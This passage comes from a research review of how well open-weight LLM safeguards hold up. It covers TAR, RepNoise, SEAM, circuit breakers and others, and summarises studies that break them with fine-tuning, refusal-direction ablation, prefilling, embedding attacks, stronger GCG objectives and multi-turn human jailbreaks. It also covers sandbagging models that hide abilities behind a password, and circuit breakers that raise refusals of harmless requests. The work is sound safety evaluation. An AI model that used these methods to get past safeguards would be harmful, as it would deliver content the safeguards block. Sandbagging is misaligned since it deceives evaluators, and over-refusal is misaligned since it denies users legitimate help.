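*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested TAR and another safeguard, RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. The RepNoise team had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the published weights of both models and kept the original threat models, in which attackers only fine-tune.

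The smallest change Qi and colleagues made was to shuffle the training examples. The RepNoise code had always presented the examples in the same order, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, using a different random seed to shuffle the examples each time. The published results fell within the range they observed, but at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 7B Chat after the same attack.

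TAR gave a similar result. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks, each with 1,000 steps and five seeds. According to the original paper, two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. In the new tests, accuracy rose above 60% in the best run of each attack.

Looking at the best run is right here because an attacker can pick the best run too. A successful run is also more useful to an attacker than a successful jailbreak, because the attacker keeps a model without the safeguard and can use it for any number of requests.

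Tamirisa and colleagues later found that their data-loading software had overridden their chosen random seeds, so their test attacks presented examples in orders already used in training TAR. This fault helps explain the difference. After correcting it, they also saw variable results at 1,000 steps, but the safeguard held consistently for the first 500. The retest therefore refutes the original claim about thousands of steps but not the revised one.

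Attacks on both safeguards also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training programs with a widely used public one. Attacks on TAR improved further when they took smaller training steps at the start and towards the end. With the original settings, the first few steps had produced enormous gradients, which Qi and colleagues suspect damaged the model before it could learn anything. Starting with smaller steps largely avoided this, and the attacker's loss then fell smoothly to zero. Much of TAR's protection thus came from making training unstable under particular settings, and an attacker who watches the loss would soon notice the instability.

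An attacker can also recover much of the WMDP-Bio score without hazardous text, by fine-tuning on TAR's retain set, the biology text whose content the safeguard was supposed to preserve. The original TAR paper had already reported that one LoRA attack largely broke the safeguard, but did not emphasise this in its security claims.

The first published TAR model also had a problem that appeared without any fine-tuning. It scored near chance on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and had people or GPT-4o read off the answers. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to their retain set, which contained a significant amount of the material they were trying to remove. They cleaned the data and trained a second model without the problem.

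But the second model often replied with nonsense when Qi and colleagues asked it 100 basic questions about harmless biology, such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds. On SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal, the share of requests it answered harmfully rose from 22.2% to 32.2%. The original evaluation had measured the loss of general ability mainly with multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without writing a coherent sentence.

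### Attacks without fine-tuning

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also edit it directly. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two attacks that need no training, directional ablation and prefilling. Directional ablation removes the refusal direction. In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer and has the model continue it.

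They tested the refusal version of TAR and SEAM, a safeguard that Wang, Zhu and Wang introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025). SEAM is designed so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model. It computes two gradients, one for learning harmful answers and one for learning useful ones, and trains the model until they point in opposite directions. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), any step that improves harmful answers makes useful ones worse. SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and makes harmful answers less likely.

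Kuo and colleagues removed the refusal direction from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at a time, at three strengths, which produced 96 versions of the model. They counted a request as a success if any version answered it harmfully. The table shows attack success rates in per cent on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5 | 10 | 97 |
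| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7 | 11 | 97 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 |

SEAM gave almost no protection against ablation on AdvBench and HarmBench. TAR did better, but its figures are less certain. Elsewhere, the paper reports 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench for the same full search, without explaining the difference. TAR's 33% on HarmBench is hard to believe, because the paper also reports reaching 66% with only 20 of the 96 versions, chosen at random.

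Counting the best of 96 versions makes the attack look stronger than any single edit is. The attack still worked with far fewer attempts when the attacker chose versions by first testing them on a separate set of requests. One version chosen this way succeeded on 84% of AdvBench requests against SEAM and 30% against TAR. Ten versions chosen this way achieved, on average, 85% of the success rate of trying all 96.

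With 96 answers per request, some of the apparent successes could be false positives from the judge. These were probably rare, since a full search of 48 versions of a smaller TAR model produced apparent successes on only 9% of AdvBench requests.

Kuo and colleagues trained both safeguards themselves, so their results may not carry over exactly to the original teams' models. They trained SEAM on the dataset used for TAR's refusal version. For TAR, they simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues used 64 and found that longer simulations gave more resistance to fine-tuning. Their TAR model also scored only 47.4% on MMLU, against 68.0% for the undefended model, so it may have resisted partly because it was less able to write a convincing harmful answer.

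These results are consistent with the claims about fine-tuning made for TAR and SEAM, but they show that the threat model was too narrow for models with published weights, because an attacker would probably try easier methods first. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same objection, noting that someone running their own copy of a model can manipulate its prompts or internal activations without changing the weights.

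### Adding ablation to the training

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which is structured much like TAR but simulates ablation instead of fine-tuning. During training, it finds the layer where removing the refusal direction most increases the probability of harmful answers. It then calculates a weight change to make those answers less likely in the ablated model, and applies that change to the original weights.

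On Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced the success rate of ablation on BeaverTails from 93% to 49% for the undefended model, from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR. It also made the otherwise undefended model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

In a second experiment, which used Llama 3.1 8B, Kuo and colleagues compared ablation with a fine-tuning attack in which a tenth of the training examples were harmful. The table shows success rates on BeaverTails, in per cent.

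| Safeguard | Fine-tuning | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART made no difference to fine-tuning by itself, so the two methods protect against different attacks. Even with both methods, the model gave harmful answers to two-thirds of the requests under ablation. The test was also fairly easy for ART, because the attack edited one layer at a time, as in ART's training. When Arditi and colleagues introduced the attack, they removed the refusal direction at every layer.

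The second experiment casts further doubt on TAR's resistance to ablation. On BeaverTails, ablation succeeded 83% of the time against TAR, compared with 26% in the first experiment. The second experiment used a different judge, but the success rate against the undefended model rose only from 85% to 99%. TAR's advantage over the undefended model shrank from 59 percentage points to 16.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for published models will require removing harmful knowledge rather than relying on refusal. The pretraining filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested are one attempt to do that.

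### Comparing defences under the same attacks

Each team had tested its safeguard with its own attacks, data and measures, which made the results hard to compare. A 2025 review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues found that researchers often report that their tampering defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while in tests by others, the best defences resisted several hundred.

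*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common test of resistance to tampering, which covers changes to a model's weights or internal representations. It takes this definition from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) and adapts that paper's harmful fine-tuning attacks.

TamperBench covers 21 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, five of them versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with a published defence. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on each:

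- fine-tuning on harmful examples, either of all the weights or with LoRA
- fine-tuning on harmful examples translated into French
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples with a jailbreak added to each
- fine-tuning on harmless text, again either of all the weights or with LoRA, to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident
- an embedding attack, which optimises the numerical vectors fed to the model in place of words.

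For every model and each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, they tried 40 combinations of training settings. This addresses Qi and colleagues' finding that a safeguard could pass or fail depending on the settings. They scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which measures whether the model complied and how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. They then reported the highest score among the combinations that reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, some attacks produced models that complied with every request but had lost most of their ability.

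For every model, at least one attack brought the score above 0.74. A form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Fine-tuning all the weights on harmful examples averaged 0.82. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones.

TAR ranked highest among the five published defences. Its worst score across the nine attacks was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct. CRL, which trains a model to separate its activations for harmful and harmless requests, came second. It reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning but barely helped against malicious attacks, where its worst score was 0.87. After malicious attacks, models with the other three defences, including circuit breakers, refused about as rarely as the undefended model.

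TAR's lead came with a large drop in MMLU-Pro performance. Before any attack, the TAR model scored 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model and about 10% for guessing. Part of the gap arose because the TAR model often failed to reply with a letter, but it still scored only 24% under a judge that allowed for this. The size of TAR's lead also depends on the scoring. Under an alternative version of the StrongREJECT judge, its average score after malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

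Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. TAR again did slightly better than most, lowering the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct, but it had no effect on the other two models. With four other defences, including CRL, the scores of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B stayed within 0.04 of their undefended scores. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, yet these models still scored at least 0.70 after malicious attacks.

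A defence could fail a test because it was reimplemented badly, so Hossain and colleagues checked several of their versions against milder attacks and found that they helped. Booster, a defence that trains a model to learn little from a step of harmful fine-tuning, reduced the score of an attacked Llama 2 7B from 0.18 to 0.03. The researchers found no benefit from another defence, RSN-Tune, even when they ran its original code.

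Some of these defences may still be useful against weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences to resist a limited attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% of the training examples harmful. The tuned version of Booster lowered Qwen3 8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but helped Llama 3 8B much less. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences still scored at least 0.82. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can limit its customers' training in this way, but a developer who publishes the weights cannot.

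## Circuit breakers and the attack in embedding space

Unlike TAR and similar safeguards, which have to survive changes to a model's weights, circuit breakers defend an unmodified model against inputs meant to get past its refusals. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that their internal processing breaks down when they begin a harmful answer. Averaged over ten tests, the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler improved one of the attacks from that evaluation and raised its success rate against the protected model from 9.6% to 100%.

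### How representation rerouting works

Zou and colleagues developed their method, representation rerouting, from RMU. When they tried a loss like RMU's, with a fixed random target, on harmful answers in general, training failed to converge. Rerouting only requires the new activations to point in a direction unrelated to the original ones, so it needs no target.

Training uses two datasets. A language model without safeguards wrote the circuit breaker set, which consists of harmful requests and harmful answers. Zou and colleagues removed examples worded too much like the HarmBench requests, because they planned to test on HarmBench. The retain set consists of ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and, for Llama 3, examples of refusals.

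The circuit breaker set has to produce the activations the model would have while writing a harmful answer. This is difficult with a model like Llama 3, which mostly refuses harmful requests. Zou and colleagues addressed this by including harmful answers without the requests that had led to them.

During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text as the model being changed. On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

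L_s = max(0, cos(h₀, h))

where h₀ is the original model's activation, h is the new model's activation for the same token, and cos is their cosine similarity. If h₀ is (1, 0) and h is (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.6 and so is the loss. Moving h to (0, 1), at right angles to h₀, brings the loss to zero. Moving it further, to (−0.6, 0.8), makes the similarity negative, but the loss stays at zero, so nothing pushes the activation past a right angle.

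On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

L_r = ‖h₀ − h‖

The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_s + α(t/2T) × L_r

where α sets the overall scale. For Llama 3, α was 10 and training lasted 150 steps. The rerouting loss therefore starts with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with a weight of 0. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Training first concentrates on disrupting harmful text and then gives more and more weight to keeping harmless text as it was.

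Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and used LoRA to train only a small set of added weights. Training took 20 minutes on one data-centre processor. To see the effect, they gave the protected Llama 3 the opening of a harmful answer to continue. From layer 10 onwards, its activations diverged sharply from the original model's while it was still processing that opening.

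### Why unfamiliar attacks were supposed to fail

Nobody can list every input that might jailbreak a model, and training against one attack often leaves a model open to others. Zou and colleagues argued that harmful outputs are easier to cover. To give a harmful answer, a model has to compute the activations that produce it, and in their view those activations do not depend on the attack. The model also writes an answer over many steps, and the attack has to keep working at every one.

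This argument assumes that a model's activations during a harmful answer are similar whether the input is strange or plain. If some inputs lead to harmful answers through activations unlike any in the circuit breaker set, rerouting may not affect them. Zou and colleagues found grounds for caution in one of their own experiments, in which they trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm and tested each model on all six. Protection was strong within the training category, but it depended on how close the test category was to the training data, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less well than training on a broad one.

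### The first evaluation

The table gives attack success rates (%) on HarmBench before and after rerouting. Zou and colleagues scored the answers with HarmBench's judge and checked the scores by hand.

| Attack | Mistral 7B, before | Mistral 7B, after | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
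| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Editing activations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

AutoDAN, TAP-Transfer and PAIR automatically generate jailbreaks in readable language. The embedding attack works directly on the vectors that represent the input. A model normally converts each input token to a vector by looking it up in a fixed table. The attack adds several extra vectors to the request and uses gradients to adjust them until the model is likely to begin with a compliant phrase. These vectors need not match any real word. Zou and colleagues called this an unrealistically strong threat model and used it as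 a stand-in for the worst case, so the 9.6% was important support for their claim about unseen attacks.

The protected models kept almost all their measured ability. Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, went from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning went from 68.8 to 68.3. Mistral's scores changed just as little. The HarmBench team's version of Mistral, trained against GCG, resisted that attack slightly better, with a 7.8% attack success rate. But its average rate over the ten tests was 31.7%, and it scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench.

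Rerouting also helped in two other settings. On a model that reads images as well as text, adversarial images succeeded 91.0% of the time before the change and 14.3% after it. Zou and colleagues also tested Llama 3 on 100 harmful requests that involved software tools, such as sending a fraudulent email. When an attacker forced the answer to begin with a tool call, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on the original model and 14% on the protected one. They also presented Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combined circuit breakers with other methods. It gave no harmful answers in nine of the ten text tests, and the embedding attack succeeded 7.9% of the time.

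The training data did not draw on the attacks in the table, but the evaluation was not fully adaptive. Zou and colleagues chose the method's settings by testing them against static attacks. The gradient-based attacks ran on the protected models, but they used standard objectives that were not adapted to rerouting.

### More refusals of harmless requests

Some of the improvement may have come from the model refusing more readily. Zou and colleagues found that Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post published by the research group Confirm Labs a few days after the models' release, reported a rise from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to provoke mistaken refusals.

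The two results are compatible. In the comments on *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one of its writers reported testing a sample of WildChat and getting figures similar to Zou's. Few WildChat requests sound dangerous, so they rarely test how a model handles borderline cases. The protected model refused, for example, a harmless request to help someone with Covid get treatment "without breaking the law". Another commenter doubted that the model was reacting only to suspicious words, since it also refused harmful requests that contained none and harmful requests in French.

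Another commenter saw little harm in refusing such suspiciously worded prompts. The writer replied that the easiest way to make a model catch more harmful requests is to make it refuse more readily, so the gain in robustness looks smaller once the rise in mistaken refusals is counted. This is a fair objection to the claim that the method barely reduces the model's usefulness. But a greater readiness to refuse probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because rerouting also cut the success rate of prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer, from 84.9% to 3.3%.

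### A better search and more attempts

Schwinn was also the first author of the earlier paper that Zou and colleagues cited for the embedding attack. He and Geisler changed the search's starting values and the optimiser, which is the rule for turning gradients into changes to the vectors. They then judged 20 generations for each request instead of one. The table shows the attack success rates, in per cent, against the two protected models.

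| Version of the embedding attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| New optimiser and starting point, 20 generations judged | 100 | 100 |

The middle row shows the effect of the better search by itself. It raised the success rate by about 42 percentage points on both models with no additional generations. An attacker in the original evaluation could have made the same changes without more access, so this result alone shows that the first test underestimated the attack.

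The last row adds more attempts, but their effect is harder to measure because the table has no row for the original search with 20 generations. If attempts were independent and requests equally difficult, 20 attempts at 9.6% each would have succeeded on about 87% of requests. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the original search's actual rate could have been much lower. The 100% success rate does show that the attack could succeed on every request in the test, which the 52% rate from single attempts could not show.

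Someone who can feed vectors into a model is running their own copy and can generate 20 answers as easily as one, so the extra attempts are reasonable for this threat model. But comparing 9.6% with 51.7% shows how much the search itself improved, since the 100% figure also depends on the extra attempts.

The judge's errors could also have inflated the result, because the attack had 20 chances per request. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 randomly chosen generations and found one that the judge had wrongly labeled harmful, but other generations for the same request were harmful. Three of 20 answers that the judge had labeled harmless were in fact harmful. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the judge's errors inflated the attack's success.

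Schwinn and Geisler's attack also reached 100% success on the other models they tested, so it doesn't show that circuit breakers are weaker than other defences. It is unrealistic against closed models, whose users can send only text. They recommend it as a sanity check on claims of robustness. If an attack this powerful seems to fail, the tester should first suspect a fault in the attack.

### Signs that the first attack was weak

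GCG and the embedding attack have the same goal, but GCG can use only real tokens. An embedding attack with the same number of positions could reproduce any string that GCG finds, and it can also use the many vectors that no text produces. With so few limits, a well-run search should almost always find a working attack. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that an attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed against an image classifier.

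The first evaluation contained evidence that its embedding attack was a poor measure of the worst case. Against the original Llama 3, without circuit breakers, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time, while prefilling, which needs no optimisation, succeeded 84.9% of the time.

On the protected Mistral model, two black-box attacks, PAIR (23.3%) and TAP-Transfer (17.5%), also succeeded more often than the white-box embedding attack (15.7%). Athalye and colleagues listed this pattern among the signs of a faulty evaluation. The comparison is not exact, because PAIR can rewrite the whole request while the embedding attack only adds to it, and on Llama 3 the embedding attack succeeded most often. Still, the Mistral results should have prompted a check of the embedding attack's setup.

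Zou and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, a small classifier that monitors the model's activations and stops the answer if it detects harm. They warned that attackers can usually defeat such classifiers easily, and that the attackers in their test did not know about this one. With the better of their two classifiers, the embedding attack succeeded 13.0% of the time on Mistral, less often than it did with rerouting. So a defence can have a low attack success rate in this test even when its developers do not expect it to survive a targeted attack.

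It is less clear why the original embedding attack did so badly. Zou and colleagues noticed that activations often became much larger once the circuit breaker took effect, although they had not trained the model to do this. RMU has a similar effect on activations, and Łucki and colleagues found that the noise it introduces disrupted GCG's search. The circuit breaker may have disrupted the original embedding attack in the same way.

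### Attacks that use text

The embedding result leaves open whether an attacker can do as well with real words. GCG usually looks for a suffix that makes one fixed, compliant opening as likely as possible. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show why this objective can mislead testers. In one example, GCG did very well on this objective by finding a suffix that gave Gemma 1.1 7B a more than 60% chance of starting with the chosen phrase, but the model then finished its answer harmlessly.

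The problem is especially relevant to circuit breakers, because they are meant to stop a model that has already begun to comply. Geisler and colleagues replaced GCG's objective with one that rewards harmful answers of any kind. During the search, the model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and the search favours suffixes that make the more harmful ones more likely. The rest of GCG stayed much the same, including the number of steps, though each step takes more computation.

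They tested 200 standard HarmBench requests, with one attempt and one scored answer for each. The new objective raised the success rate from 35% to 73% on the ordinary Llama 3 8B and from 2% to 23% on the version with circuit breakers. The number of attempts did not change, so the increase came from the better objective.

The paper's abstract gives a larger figure for circuit breakers, 50%, but it covers only requests for which Geisler and colleagues had already broken the ordinary Llama 3. They used its harmful answers to guide the search on the protected model. Comparing 50% of this subset with 2% of all 200 requests exaggerates the gain. The attack is still realistic for anyone with the protected model's weights, because the ordinary Llama 3 is public.

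The same judge guided the search and scored the final answers, so the attack could have exploited the judge's errors. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random sample of answers, but they noticed that the protected model often began to stutter late in its answers. This suggests that rerouting still had some effect and that the success rate overstates how useful some of the answers were.

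*Breaking Circuit Breakers* had raised the issue of the fixed opening months earlier, reporting that the protected model was moderately vulnerable when the attack aimed for a different opening. A commenter objected that the opening was chosen and tested on the same single request, which is a good reason not to treat the result as a success rate. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* also reported a white-box attack that used the model's internal activations to guide the search and broke the model even when the prompt had to be fluent. Geisler and colleagues later measured success across a large set of requests, which neither of these experiments had done.

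Static attacks have had far less success, even with many attempts. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write nonsense suffixes quickly. Trying 200 suffixes per request got the ordinary Llama 2 7B Chat to comply with 95 of 100 test requests. They then added circuit breakers to Llama using Zou's published training code, and the attack failed on all 100.

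When Kumar and colleagues extended the test to all 520 requests in AdvBench, the attack succeeded on 10, or about 2%. The wider test was easier for the attacker because it included requests they had used to train the suffix writer. Of roughly 104,000 suffixes, 65 worked. The researchers suspect that these produced internal states unlike any in the circuit breakers' training, which the original argument about harmful outputs did not account for.

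The suffix writer was trained on suffixes that worked on the ordinary Llama 2 and was never adjusted to the protected version. The result is therefore good evidence that circuit breakers stop attacks carried over from an unprotected model, even at 200 attempts per request, but much weaker evidence that they stop an attacker who can run the search on the protected model itself, as Geisler and colleagues did.

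In a later comparison, *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast on Llama 3. They call circuit breakers "a meaningful single defense" because they cut the success rate of one prompt attack from 82% to 6%, but a combination of two attacks still succeeded 78% of the time.

### Circuit breakers on models that hide an ability

Some of the best evidence for rerouting comes from a study of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) fine-tuned models to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the correct answers without the password.

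Their main method edits activations at a few layers, setting the component along a direction to the value it has when the password is present. Directional ablation, a related method, removes that component instead. On a model with only the password lock, the edit recovered 99% of the lost accuracy. After Le and colleagues added circuit breakers to the lock, the same edit recovered −11%, meaning accuracy fell slightly below its locked level.

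Ablation failed too, as did more complicated edits that moved the whole activation towards its unlocked state. One of these reproduced the unlocked activations quite closely at the layers it edited, but the model's answers did not improve. Le and colleagues explain that the added weights reroute the activations again at later layers each time the model runs, so a fixed edit at an earlier layer does not last. The model kept its underlying ability, since its accuracy with the password stayed within four percentage points of the original model's, and removing the circuit breaker's added weights restored the plain lock.

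Le and colleagues also optimised one set of input vectors for use with every question, and this recovered at most 2%. Schwinn and Geisler had instead optimised vectors for each request separately. Le and colleagues accept that attacks like Schwinn and Geisler's break circuit breakers, and claim only that the fixed interventions they tried did not.

Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the lost accuracy on these models. This is weak evidence that circuit breakers resist fine-tuning in general, because they gave almost no protection against malicious fine-tuning in TamperBench.

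The result also depended on how the answers were scored. Le and colleagues tested their edit on a circuit-broken model that another team had published. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the hidden ability when they compared only the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery was 35% counting only coherent answers. Scoring by letter probabilities can therefore make circuit breakers, like unlearning, look weaker than they are.

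### Why "partially broken" is the accurate verdict

Circuit breakers still gave some protection in tests that followed Schwinn and Geisler's attack. Suffixes from Kumar's model succeeded on nearly every test request against Llama 2 without circuit breakers, and on none with them. The embedding attack broke every model on which Schwinn and Geisler tried it, so its success does not show that circuit breakers add no protection. Even the adapted suffix attack by Geisler and colleagues succeeded 23% of the time against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, compared with 73% without them.

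The more ambitious claim, that rerouting works regardless of the attack, did fail. The protected models could still produce harmful answers, and attackers who searched on those models found inputs that produced them. The 9.6% figure for the embedding attack is also no longer useful as a worst-case estimate.

How much protection remains depends mainly on who has the weights. Anyone who wants harmful answers from Llama 3 or Mistral can download the original model instead of the protected version. Circuit breakers are more useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because its customers can't submit vectors or run a gradient search on the model. But those customers can hold long conversations with it, and Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations.

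## Human testers and adaptive attackers against many defences

In a single-turn test, the attacker sends only one message, whereas someone using a chatbot can read the reply and try again. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced testers to hold longer conversations with four defended models. The testers got harmful answers to between 52% and 88% of requests. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

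### Half an hour in a chat window

Li, Han and most of their colleagues worked at Scale AI, a company that tests language models commercially. They used 240 HarmBench requests, leaving out the ones about copyright, and attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct:

- representation rerouting, the circuit-breaker method that disrupts a model's activations when it begins a harmful answer
- latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a model's activations during training so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbance
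- DERTA, which trains a model to break off and refuse even after it has started a harmful answer
- Cygnet, which combines circuit breakers with other methods and was available only through its developer's interface.

The testers had black-box access. They could send unlimited messages and choose between three temperatures, but they could not see the model's probabilities or write the start of its reply. Most had already tested at least three leading language models before those models were released.

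One tester worked on each request for at most 30 minutes. If that tester got only part of a harmful answer, a second one started from scratch. A reviewer then checked each claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, another tester tried, and a second reviewer checked the new result. GPT-4o then applied HarmBench's judging instructions to every approved success and could overrule the reviewers. A single request could therefore take up to three testers and 90 minutes.

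For comparison, Li, Han and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks, with HarmBench's default settings, on the three defences with published weights. Two of the attacks used gradients, and the other four used only the model's output. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. In the middle row, a request counts as a success if any of the six attacks worked.

| Attack | Representation rerouting | LAT | DERTA | Cygnet |
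|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Six automated attacks combined | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | not run |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4 | 5.8 | 35.0 | not run |

According to the paper's abstract, the testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported attack success rates in the single digits. That is true of Cygnet and LAT, but they succeeded only 52% of the time against representation rerouting. DERTA was weak even against the automated attacks.

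Almost 92% of the successful conversations needed more than one turn. A successful attack took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The team later published 537 of the conversations without the models' replies, and these contain between five and six prompts each on average.

### The two sets of figures for Cygnet

Li, Han and colleagues compare their 70.4% success rate against Cygnet with the 0% that they say all earlier attacks scored in the original paper. The table in that paper, by Zou and colleagues, shows 0% for nine of ten tests but 7.9% for the embedding attack. Li, Han and colleagues explain in their appendix that they left this attack out because a chat user cannot carry it out. That is a good reason to exclude it from the comparison, but their claim about "all" earlier attacks is still wrong.

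The testers also used the developer's interface, which let them continue a conversation after the circuit breaker detected harmful content, whereas Cygnet's public chat page ended it. The 70.4% counts only requests on which they succeeded before the circuit breaker triggered, and including later successes raises it to 77.5%. The testers may also have used a different system prompt from the one Zou and colleagues used. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of 70 percentage points.

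Automated attacks in Zou's tests succeeded on average 0.8% of the time against Cygnet and 3.8% against Llama 3 with circuit breakers alone (representation rerouting), but the human testers succeeded more often against Cygnet than against the rerouting model. Their comments suggest one reason. Once the rerouting model produced gibberish, it kept doing so, and the tester had to restart or go back to an earlier point. After Cygnet refused, a tester could often continue the conversation. Differences in skill may also have contributed, because the group of testers, at least six for each defence, changed during the study.

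The testers also found the defended models frustrating to use. One who had worked on several considered every one too safe and would not have wanted to use any of them. This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with the rise in mistaken refusals that *Breaking Circuit Breakers* measured.

### Why human and automated rates are hard to compare

The human testers could read each refusal and change their approach, while the automated attacks had a single turn and were not adjusted for the defence. The testers worked within a time limit, and the automated attacks had a fixed number of steps or amount of computing. The researchers estimate that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks.

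A human jailbreak counted as a success only if the tester, a reviewer and GPT-4o all approved it, while an automated one needed approval only from GPT-4o and one reviewer. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the human jailbreaks that reviewers had approved, depending on the defence. The human success rates may therefore be slightly too low, although the testers had more freedom than the automated attacks.

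Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the figures one-to-one. Their experiment also cannot show whether human ingenuity or the extra turns mattered more, because they did not limit any testers to one turn or run an automated attack over several. They considered Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, but its code was not public at the time.

Weak automated attacks account for some of the gap. With default settings, GCG succeeded against representation rerouting on only 2.9% of requests. Geisler and colleagues later gave GCG a better search objective, which raised its success rate to 23% against the same kind of model, still in a single turn.

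These problems affect the comparison more than the human success rates. An attacker with a chat window and a modest amount of time could get each of the four models to give harmful answers to more than half of the requests. However, the results do not include an undefended Llama 3, so they cannot show how much harder the defences made the testers' work. One tester thought the LAT model was only marginally harder to break than the ordinary one.

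### Biology questions for an unlearned model

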